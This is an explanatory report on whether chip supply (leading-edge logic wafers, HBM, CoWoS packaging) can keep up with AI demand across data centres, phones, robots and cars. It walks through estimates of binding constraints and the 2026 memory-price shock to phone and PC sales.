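# Can chip supply keep up with AI in data centres, edge devices, humanoid robots and vehicles?

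## What AI hardware is made of, and why four uses compete for it

AI hardware consists of the processors and memory chips that train and run artificial-intelligence models, and the machines that hold them. Most of it is in data centres, where the main processors are AI accelerators. These are chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Data centres handle both training, which creates a model, and inference, which runs it for users. Some inference also happens on phones, PCs and cameras (together called edge devices), in humanoid robots, and in cars that drive themselves or assist a driver.

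Few companies can make the parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds chips to other firms' designs, does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, according to the research group Epoch AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate memory. If AI spreads through data centres, devices, robots and cars at the same time, the four uses will draw on the same supply of some scarce inputs, but mostly not of others. Following one accelerator through the factory helps show which inputs they share.

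### From wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators on its N4 process, an improved version of its 5-nanometre (nm) generation, N5. "Leading-edge" here means the 5 nm class and below, which includes the newer N3 and N2 generations. A finished wafer holds dozens of copies of one rectangular circuit. Testing the wafer and cutting it into separate pieces, called dies, takes another one to four weeks, according to Epoch AI's methodology. The die that does the calculating is called the logic die.

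A logic die needs memory to supply it with data. DRAM is the working memory of nearly every computer, and accelerators use a special form of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several DRAM dies stacked on top of one another. The stacks sit beside the logic die so that data can move between them quickly. The amount of HBM per chip has grown fast, from 80 GB in Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, to 288 GB in the later B300.

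Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks. Almost all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which attaches them to an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them. Interposers are also made on 300 mm wafers, so packaging capacity has its own count in wafers per month, separate from the count for logic. Failures at this stage are expensive because they also waste the package's good logic dies and memory. Epoch AI models yields (the fraction of packages that work) of 95–99% for the mature form of CoWoS and somewhat less for the more complex form that Blackwell needs.

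After final assembly and testing, the accelerator goes into a server with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. A single Blackwell GPU draws about 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), a study for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. A delivered chip can still wait some time for a building to house it. Epoch AI's component counts leave out servers, networking and power.

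In its analysis of 2025 supply, Epoch AI estimated that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that CoWoS packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. The designer has to buy HBM before packaging begins, so the memory also has a lag of at least 8 weeks. Epoch AI's later quarterly model uses 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14, because it counts from when TSMC completes the wafer. (The FAQ for the same dataset gives 12.) These are typical durations from industry sources, and nobody outside the companies can observe them for individual chips. On the 16-week figure, an accelerator that ships at the end of December needs a logic die from early September, so a company that decides in November that it wants more chips by the end of the year is too late, even if the factory has room.

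### What phones, robots and cars share with the data centre

Like an accelerator, a phone needs a logic die and DRAM. The DRAM is usually LPDDR, a low-power kind that suits batteries, and the packaging is simpler and cheaper than CoWoS. Phones therefore don't need HBM or CoWoS, two of the accelerator's specialised inputs, but they rely on the same logic and DRAM factories.

Whether different uses compete for the same logic production lines depends on the process generation. *Chip manufacturing*, from the German technology site heise online, names Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek as presumably the largest customers for TSMC's 3 nm process, while Nvidia's accelerators were still on N4. Phone chips and Nvidia GPUs could therefore both be "leading-edge" but be made on different production lines. That separation is disappearing. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 already use 3 nm, and TSMC plans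 to convert N5 factories to N3, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

Robot chips have moved in the same direction. Orin, the previous model in Nvidia's Jetson line of small robot computers, used a Samsung process that data-centre chips did not. Its successor, Thor, uses TSMC's N4, as Blackwell data-centre GPUs do. Chiam and colleagues expect the next two generations to follow the data-centre line onto N3 and N2. They also expect Nvidia to favour the data centre when wafers are short, because its gross margin is in the mid-to-high 70s per cent on a Blackwell GPU and in the mid-60s on a Jetson module.

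Thor has 128 GB of LPDDR. A robot has no HBM, but its memory competes with HBM because both are made from DRAM wafers, and a memory maker has to choose which to make from each wafer. Chiam and colleagues find that HBM is absorbing most new DRAM capacity, leaving phones and robots to compete for the rest.

Of the four uses, cars overlap least with the others in the hardware they need. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists automotive products in volume production on its 7 nm process, which is older than the leading edge as defined here. A self-driving car's computer needs hardware closer to a robot's, so the overlap should grow as cars become more autonomous.

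The table gives the usual pattern. Exceptions exist in every column.

| Input | Data-centre accelerator | Phone or PC | Humanoid robot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | Yes | Yes, in newer models | Yes, with Thor-class computers | Partly; some automotive chips use 7 nm |
| DRAM wafers | Yes, mainly as HBM | Yes, as LPDDR or standard PC memory | Yes, as LPDDR | Yes, often as LPDDR |
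| HBM stacks | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no |
| CoWoS packaging | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no |

The "no" entries in the table cover only the hardware inside the machine. A device or robot can also offload, which means sending part of its computation to a data centre. A robot that does its planning on a distant GPU uses a share of that GPU's HBM and CoWoS, and may carry a smaller chip of its own as a result. The same is true of a phone assistant that answers from the cloud.

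TSMC makes chips for data centres, edge devices and vehicles. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of its revenue, smartphones 21% and automotive chips 4%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). TSMC's high-performance computing category includes every processor and graphics chip from the notebook class upwards, so the 68% covers laptop chips as well as AI chips such as Blackwell GPUs.

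### How many dies fit on a wafer

To compare a robot chip with a data-centre chip, one needs to know how much wafer each takes. For a wafer of diameter d and a square die of area S, the standard estimate of the number of whole dies is

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of a die. That overstates the count, because rectangles don't tile a circle and the ones on the rim are incomplete. The second term corrects for this. *ECO-CHIP* (2023), a paper on the carbon footprint of chips, explains that a die needs clearance of half its diagonal from the wafer's edge. The diagonal of a square of area S is √(2S). Reducing the circle's radius by half of that and dividing the smaller circle's area by S gives the formula, plus a constant of about 1.6 dies that the formula ignores.

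For a 400 mm² die, about the size of Thor, on a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 176.7 and the second is 33.3, which leaves about 143 dies. At a yield of 70%, about 100 of them work. A million such chips need about 10,000 wafers, the same figure that Chiam and colleagues give for a million Jetson-class chips in 2030. Real wafers hold slightly fewer usable dies. Epoch AI's model allows for 3 mm of unusable edge, and if that means a 3 mm ring around the whole wafer, the count before defects falls to about 137.

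Larger dies waste more of the wafer's rim and are more likely to contain a defect. At 800 mm², near the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, the formula gives about 65 dies, less than half the 143 at 400 mm². *SIAM* (2021), a paper on accelerators assembled from small dies, estimates costs with a simple model that treats defects as randomly scattered. It sets yield equal to e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the die's area. If 70% of the 400 mm² dies work, the model gives a yield of 49% at 800 mm² in the same factory, or about 32 good dies per wafer instead of 100.

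An accelerator with two of these large dies would then need about 63,000 logic wafers per million units, or 66,000 if one package in twenty fails. These figures are probably too high, because designers often switch off a damaged block and sell the rest of the die. Epoch AI uses yields of 50–85% for advanced logic. Even so, a million accelerators would take much more factory capacity than a million robots, something like 60,000 wafers compared with 10,000.

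### Wafers, chips, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Forecasts of AI hardware use several units, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them.

Chip factories usually measure capacity in wafer starts per month, but wafer counts are a poor guide to revenue. Hardwareluxx reports that 2 nm and 3 nm wafers were a fairly small part of the 4.476 million wafers TSMC shipped in the third quarter of 2026, but brought in 41% of its wafer revenue. TSMC's sales can therefore rise steeply while its wafer output barely changes.

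One AI chip can do several times the work of another, so analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the mix had shifted towards more powerful chips. A forecast of packaging demand would start from the 65% increase and adjust for the size of the new packages, while the doubling is the better guide to how much AI the chips can run.

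H100-equivalents are also based on specifications on paper, and they leave out memory. A budget that counted only H100-equivalents would therefore make robots' hardware needs look almost negligible. Thor, a robot chip, has roughly a fourteenth of a B300's computing power, so a million Thors equal some 71,000 B300s. But the Thors contain 128 million GB of DRAM and the B300s about 21 million, so Thor has around six times as much memory per unit of computing power.

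Data centre capacity is usually measured in gigawatts because power supply often limits where data centres can be built. In January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips came to over 15 million H100-equivalents and over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent, but the ratio is a poor guide to 2030 because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's power figures add up the rated maximum draw of the chips, and a whole data centre draws about twice as much. If a one-gigawatt site has half its power left for Blackwell GPUs at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts each, it holds around 360,000 to 420,000 of them, half the number you would get by ignoring the overhead.

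Gigawatts are a poor measure of the other three uses' demand for chips. A million Thors at 40 to 130 watts each would draw at most 0.13 gigawatts, but they would still need wafers and memory. The safest way to add up all four uses is to count physical inputs, meaning wafers of logic and wafers or gigabytes of DRAM, and to use the other units only to describe what the hardware does.

### High prices, shortages and binding constraints

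People in the industry use "shortage" for at least three situations, and Apple went through two of them in 2026.

One is a high price. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors in July that the company was paying more for memory each quarter and expected further rises, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns of Growing Supply Constraints for iPhone, iPad, and Mac* (2026). Apple could still buy memory. *Apple outpaces sales expectations* (Herrera, 2026) reports that iPhone revenue in the following quarter was $57.58 billion, a record for the season, and that Apple's gross margin was 47.9%, slightly above the year before, though tariff refunds supplied about one percentage point of that margin.

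In a shortage at the current price, by contrast, buyers would pay that price for more chips but cannot get them. On the same July call, Cook said that Apple faced this kind of shortage in advanced logic, with the limited availability of advanced nodes holding back the iPhone, iPad and Mac. He blamed demand beyond Apple's own forecast and said that suppliers were not at fault. A large customer would be expected to say this publicly about a supplier it depends on, but the production lags make his account plausible. TSMC's management said in October that demand for AI chips was still far above what it could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Apple's record quarter shows that output need not fall during such a shortage, even though buyers want more than they can get at that price.

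The two situations are more alike than they seem. When a seller lets the price rise far enough, some buyers give up or make do with less, and the shortage is no longer visible. NVIDIA now offers a robot computer with 32 GB of memory, a quarter of what Thor's 128 GB version has, and presents it partly as a way to cut costs "amid high memory prices". Those customers may use less memory although nobody refused to sell them more, so a high price can be a sign that the industry as a whole has reached a physical limit, even when each firm can buy what it is willing to pay for.

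That physical limit is the binding constraint, the input whose scarcity sets total output. Suppose that in one month accelerator makers can get enough logic dies for 100,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 80,000 and enough HBM for 60,000. They can finish only 60,000, and raising the supply of logic dies by half would not change that. Raising the supply of HBM by half would provide enough memory for 90,000 accelerators, but output would reach only 80,000 because packaging would then be the limit. The 50% increase in HBM would therefore raise output by 33%, and any further increase would require more packaging.

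Epoch AI estimates that packaging was the tightest input for accelerators in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then quickly expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity, and by the second half of 2025 HBM had become the tightest input.

The effect of AI demand on phones, robots and cars depends heavily on which input limits accelerator production. When CoWoS packaging is the limit, it also caps how much logic and DRAM data centres can use, which partly protects makers of other devices, who don't need CoWoS. That protection shrinks as packaging capacity expands, because accelerator makers can use more logic wafers and memory, and they bid for both in the same markets as everyone else. If HBM is the limit instead, memory makers have a reason to turn more DRAM wafers into HBM, which raises costs even for phones and robots that contain no HBM.

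## Where AI chips took their wafers, packaging and memory: estimates from production and sales data

The input that limits accelerator production depends on how much of each input AI already uses. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and of HBM (measured by value), but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm logic wafers. Most of the other logic wafers went into phones, PCs and networking chips.

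Nobody publishes AI chips' shares of packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic wafers, so Epoch AI inferred them. A later, quarterly version of its model estimates that AI chips took about 87% of the packaging, 90% of the HBM and 10% of the logic wafers. Nvidia alone took 59% of the packaging, 69% of the HBM and 7% of the logic wafers.

### From revenue to wafers

Chip designers rarely say how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from revenue. Nvidia, for example, reported $111 billion of revenue from computing products between February and October 2025. Epoch AI splits totals like this among chip models, using details from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it uses Broadcom's revenue.

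Unsold chips have also used up wafers and memory, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the inventories and write-downs that Nvidia and AMD report. The adjustment is large, since Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Earlier that year, US export restrictions had left Nvidia unable to sell another 600,000 to 700,000 chips of a different model, the H20.

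The next step turns chips into components:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

All three estimates include packaging yield to account for the parts lost in failed packages. A million B300s contain 288 million GB of HBM, but if one package in twenty fails, Nvidia has to buy about 303 million GB.

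Epoch AI then estimates the total supply of each component. For logic, it uses TSMC's revenue, which TSMC breaks down by process generation. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3 nm wafers brought in $8.01 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. For packaging, Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. For HBM, it relies mainly on Micron's statements that the whole market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

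To allow for production lags, the first version of the model compares 2025's accelerators with logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and shifts the supply periods for packaging and memory by about eight weeks. The adjusted supply is 3.2–3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers and about $31.6 billion of HBM.

Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each uncertain quantity a low, a likely and a high value, draws a random value for each, calculates the shares, and repeats this many times. It reports the median result and the range containing 90% of the results.

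The two versions of the estimate roughly agree on how many logic wafers AI used and differ mainly in the total they divide by. In the earlier version, 12% of 3.2–3.5 million is about 380,000 to 420,000 wafers. The later version compares demand with calendar-year supply, which was about 3.8 million wafers based on its quarterly figures, and 10% of that is about 380,000.

The later version also implies that the four designers used about 560,000 packaging wafers, which is more than the number of logic wafers they used. That makes sense because an interposer has to be large enough to hold the memory stacks as well as the logic dies. The world had only about a sixth as much CoWoS capacity as leading-edge logic capacity in 2025, so the same accelerators could use most of the CoWoS capacity but only a small share of the logic capacity.

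### How well the estimates hold up

Errors in the chip counts cause errors in the component shares, and revisions to the counts can be large. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to figures that Amazon had disclosed. Amazon's share of each component is small, though, and Nvidia's matters most. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates because it can check them against shipment totals that Nvidia has disclosed.

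Die sizes, yields and the number of packages per wafer are also mostly third-party estimates. The first version of the model left out any stocks of parts held for Google and Amazon, so its figures for the two companies' use are probably too low.

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, and Nvidia and its rivals buy the newest and most expensive kinds, so their share of HBM in gigabytes is probably below 90%. The estimates leave out the ordinary DRAM in AI servers, which phones and robots compete for more directly than for HBM.

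Some outside figures are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, and Epoch AI's model gives 187,000. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, puts the four designers' share of HBM by value in 2025 at 95%, compared with Epoch AI's 90%. Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its packaging capacity figures from TrendForce and another industry source, SemiWiki.

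A better test is to start from packaging capacity and work forward to chips and electricity, without using chip revenue, as de Vries-Gao (2025) did in *Artificial intelligence*, published in *Joule*. Analysts estimated TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024, with 48% of the 2024 total, or about 158,000 wafers, going to Nvidia. De Vries-Gao assigned 115,000 of Nvidia's wafers to the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and, at 29 chips per wafer, calculated a total of 3.3 million Hopper chips for the year.

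The estimate of 158,000 wafers for Nvidia is about a sixth below Epoch AI's figure for the same year. That is good agreement between one method that starts from production data and another that starts from sales data, although both rely on analysts' estimates of packaging. Chip estimates can depend heavily on the assumed number of chips per packaging wafer. For Blackwell, Morgan Stanley estimated 14, while De Vries-Gao cautiously used seven, which halves the number of chips from the same wafers.

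The study was mainly about electricity. De Vries-Gao estimated that the Nvidia and AMD accelerators made in 2023 and 2024 had a combined rated power of 3.8 gigawatts. Including other companies' accelerators and the rest of each server raised the total to 12 gigawatts. The 12-gigawatt figure is much less certain because about 43% of the packaging went to other companies, mainly for Google's TPUs, and de Vries-Gao had to assume that those chips drew as much power per packaging wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's.

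### How much AI hardware exists now

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, and Google was a distant second.

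Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that computing power grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Designers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so the total by mid-2026 should be about 31 million. This estimate is approximate because it combines two Epoch AI publications six months apart. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch AI for a count of about 20 million physical chips in data centres in mid-2026, which would make the average chip about as powerful as one and a half H100s.

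Epoch AI finds that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The second rate includes the surge of 2023, when the amount sold each quarter grew about sixfold. The amount sold each quarter is the better measure to compare with factory output, though part of its growth comes from better chips and needs no extra wafers.

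Better chips matter even more for inference. Li's 4.6-fold figure refers to an index of how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve at once, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one GB300, a Blackwell chip, equals eight H200s on this index. The GB300 has about twice the H200's HBM, so each gigabyte of scarce memory supports roughly four times as much inference. These figures are modelled, and in a test with one large model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The index also gives a much smaller gain, about 2.2-fold, from the GB300 to Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

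### Why accelerators moved to 3 nm together

Nvidia's accelerators also move from N4 to N3 with Rubin, and the other big designers have moved to N3 at nearly the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a March analysis for SemiAnalysis, lists Google's TPUv7 and its successor, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400 among the chips that use N3. The processors and network switches that surround Rubin use it too.

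SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate is 12%, but it covers a different year and set of factories. It is for 2025 and includes both 3 nm, where Apple alone probably used more wafers than all four AI designers, and the whole 5 nm family, where most accelerators were then made. The SemiAnalysis model covers only N3, after accelerators have moved to it, and also counts AI servers' processors and networking chips, which Epoch AI leaves out.

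A rough calculation puts them on the same scale. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC shipped about 385,000 3 nm wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At that rate for a full year, a 60% share would be about 920,000 wafers, more than twice what the four designers used on all leading-edge lines in 2025. World output at 3 to 5 nm in the same quarter was equivalent to about 4.3 million wafers a year. AI's N3 wafers would be about 21% of that in 2026, before counting Blackwell's N4 wafers. AI's share of leading-edge logic has probably at least doubled, but it is still well short of 60%.

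In *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, Prickett Morgan (2026) put AI's share of TSMC's revenue at about a third in July. This should be higher than AI's share of TSMC's wafers, because revenue can include packaging and the newest wafers cost more.

Timing made the shortage of N3 capacity worse. According to TrendForce, in *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm between the second half of 2025 and 2026, before high-end phone and PC chips had moved to 2 nm in large numbers. For a while, all three needed 3 nm capacity. Chip designers couldn't easily switch to Samsung or Intel, because both were behind TSMC at 3 nm and the designers had committed to a process one to three years earlier.

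TSMC could not respond quickly either. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI build-out began in late 2022 but that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. New machines need cleanroom space, which takes time to build. In the meantime TSMC has moved some N3 process steps to other factories and is running the lines beyond their nominal capacity.

### Which input sets the limit

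The four designers used an estimated 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83–86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded. Epoch AI estimates that their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 97% by the end of 2025. Part of that rise came from US export controls, which cut Chinese buyers off from HBM after a burst of stockpiling in late 2024.

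A component made almost entirely for AI would show a high share even if it were plentiful, so a high share doesn't prove that an input limits production. The fall in packaging's share while accelerator output kept rising is better evidence, and it suggests that packaging had stopped limiting production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that the HBM shortage will last through 2027. It calls logic a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025, because AI designers could outbid phone makers for existing wafers instead of waiting for new factories, but predicts that logic supply will tighten as accelerators move to 3 nm.

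SemiAnalysis thinks this has already happened. Chiam and colleagues name N3 wafers as one of the biggest constraints of 2026, if not the biggest, and memory as the next. They say CoWoS packaging is tight but easing, and argue that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its N3 wafer supply can fill.

TrendForce disagrees about packaging. In April 2026 it said that the CoWoS shortage had continued without a break since 2023, and expected it to ease only slightly in 2027. In November another Taiwanese research firm, DIGITIMES, still found TSMC's CoWoS lines full, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES estimated 2027 demand at about 180,000 wafers a month, compared with the 90,000 to 110,000 a month that Epoch AI's sources expected TSMC to reach by the end of 2026.

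Some of this disagreement is only apparent. CoWoS comes in several versions, and in mid-2025 the version for Blackwell stayed in short supply while stocks of the older one built up, so reports of a packaging shortage and of spare capacity could both be right. Packaging lines may also be full without being the only limit on accelerator output. If TSMC sizes its packaging capacity to match its N3 wafer output, both will be full, and adding packaging alone would produce no more accelerators.

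DIGITIMES expects packaging orders for AMD and Nvidia server processors to spill over to two other packaging companies, ASE and Amkor. Other companies can therefore meet at least some of the excess demand for packaging, whereas only TSMC makes N3 wafers.

The limit also differs between companies. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026, and Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July. A shortage of N3 wafers can't have directly held back most of the accelerators Nvidia sold in the first half of the year, because those were made on N4. Google was more exposed. TrendForce reports that Nvidia anticipated the shortages and reserved wafers, packaging and HBM early, while Google and others that booked too late had enough of some parts and too few of others.

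On this evidence, HBM was probably the main limit on AI chip supply in late 2025. During 2026, N3 wafers became at least as serious a limit for the chips that use them, with memory close behind. The case for packaging as the overall limit is weaker, though DIGITIMES's findings are the most recent and the SemiAnalysis model dates from March.

Several kinds of data could show which component limits supply. Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of 2025, just before the move to N3. The same series for 2026 would show whether packaging use has returned to 98% or stayed near 85%. Inventories would be more direct evidence, because unused HBM should build up if logic is the limit, and finished dies should build up if HBM is. Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials and $8.8 billion of unfinished products in January 2026, but did not say how much of either was HBM or bare dies.

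Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving about 109,000 N3 wafers, a quarter of the phone industry's 2026 total, to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUv7s. That is about 156,000 wafers per million Rubins. Counting only each GPU's two large dies gives about 60,000, so the higher figure probably includes the chips around each GPU. If phone makers give up wafers and accelerator output rises by about as much as calculated, logic was the limit, whereas little or no rise would mean the limit was memory or packaging.

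Memory is harder to shift from consumer devices to AI chips. A 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the freed wafers could meet only about a quarter of that demand. Memory makers also have less reason to switch than they used to, because by March 2026 ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM.

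## What prices, waiting times and lost phone sales show

Market data run to late 2026, almost a year beyond Epoch AI's component estimates. If factories can't make as many chips as buyers want, prices and delivery times should rise, and the buyers who gain least from each chip should drop out. All of this happened in the memory chip market in 2026, and makers of cheap phones lost the most sales. Customers for logic chips and packaging waited or went without, but prices changed much less.

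### The memory shortage and its causes

The shortage began in late 2025. In August 2026, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) wrote in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that the cost of DRAM and of NAND flash, the memory that stores files, had more than quadrupled in a year. All three work for IDC, a market-research firm that tracks phone and PC sales.

Prices are still rising, but more slowly. Average DRAM prices rose 47% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 13–18% in the third quarter, as reported in TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). It expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth. The firm's quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), start at 5–10%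 and shrink to 0–5% by the second half. Compounded, these increases would leave prices at the end of 2027 8–31% higher than a year earlier.

One cause is that HBM uses three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expect this to approach four times with HBM4, the version in Rubin. Most of the extra area is needed for speed. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, says in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a stack of HBM4 has 2,048 data connections and moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across an edge 11 to 13 mm wide. Ordinary DRAM would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second across the same edge. The circuits for those connections, and the vertical wires that run through the stack, take up silicon that could otherwise store data.

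Stacking also wastes dies. If each die in a 12-die stack has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only about 89% of stacks work, because one bad die spoils the other eleven. Nvidia's speed targets for HBM4 make acceptable yields even harder to reach.

Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of 2026 demand for DRAM bits. If each HBM bit takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of other DRAM, that 9% would need 22–28% of DRAM wafers.

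The other cause is that memory makers had stopped building factories. Patel says they lost money in 2023, when prices were very low, and built no new ones for three or four years. Demand for memory then rose in 2024 with models that reason at length, because a model has to store intermediate results for all the text it is working on. Memory prices took about a year to rise, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. A factory takes two years to build, so the first large additions to supply should arrive in late 2027 or 2028. Until then the makers lack cleanroom space for new machines. To get more, Micron bought a factory in Taiwan from a company that makes older kinds of chips.

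The delay may have been reasonable. If a company orders a memory factory when prices are high, the factory opens two years later, when prices may have collapsed, as they had by 2023. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, with the new capacity going first to AI and other servers, where margins are higher.

High memory prices also distort the spending figures often used to track AI's growth. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, with DRAM and NAND making up 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Taking 2025's spending as 100, the total would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but non-memory spending would fall from 105 to 95, or about 9%. Some of the extra memory spending would buy more memory, but a good part of it would go to higher prices.

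### Fewer phones and PCs, at higher prices

Phone and PC makers have to buy the chips that data centres leave. IDC's December forecast is that phone shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Shipments were last below a billion in 2012. IDC expects the average phone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% to 255 million in 2026 and 11.2% to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005, and PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027.

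The average price exaggerates what happens to any one phone, because cheap phones are disappearing from the average. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Its figures imply an average price of about $455 in 2025. Suppose that phones under $200 sold for $130 on average that year, which means that the rest sold for about $690. If neither price changed, the loss of cheap phones would still lift the average to about $585 by 2027, which is more than half of the forecast rise. (This overstates the effect a little, since a phone that goes from $190 to $210 leaves the cheap group without leaving the shops.)

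Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory is a larger part of their cost. Patel estimated in March that the 12 GB of DRAM in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and would cost about $150 at the new prices. The extra $100 is a tenth of the price of a $1,000 phone. The memory in a $150 phone with 4 GB would cost about $35 more, which is nearly a quarter of the phone's price, and its maker has little margin to absorb the increase. Popal and colleagues found that shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027.

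The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi's shipments, for example, fell 29.1% in the third quarter while its average phone price rose 39.8%, according to 72news.ru's *Спрос ИИ на память обвалил мировой прогноз поставок смартфонов* (2026). Together, these figures imply that its phone revenue fell by only about 1%.

Forecasters were slow to see how large the fall in phone sales would be. A year ago, IDC expected a decline of just 0.9% for 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026*. By February it expected a 12.9% decline, but Popal and Jeronimo (2026) still expected a 2% recovery in 2027. Patel's March forecast was the most drastic. He said that sales might drop to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

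| Forecast | Phones in 2026 | Phones in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, December 2025 | −0.9% | – |
| IDC, February 2026 | −12.9%, about 1.1 billion | +2% |
| Patel, March 2026 | 800 million | 500–600 million |
| IDC, August 2026 | −16.7%, just over 1 billion | −2.9%, about 1.03 billion |
| Counterpoint, November 2026 | – | −6% |
| IDC, December 2026 | −14%, 1.09 billion | −12.6%, 953 million |

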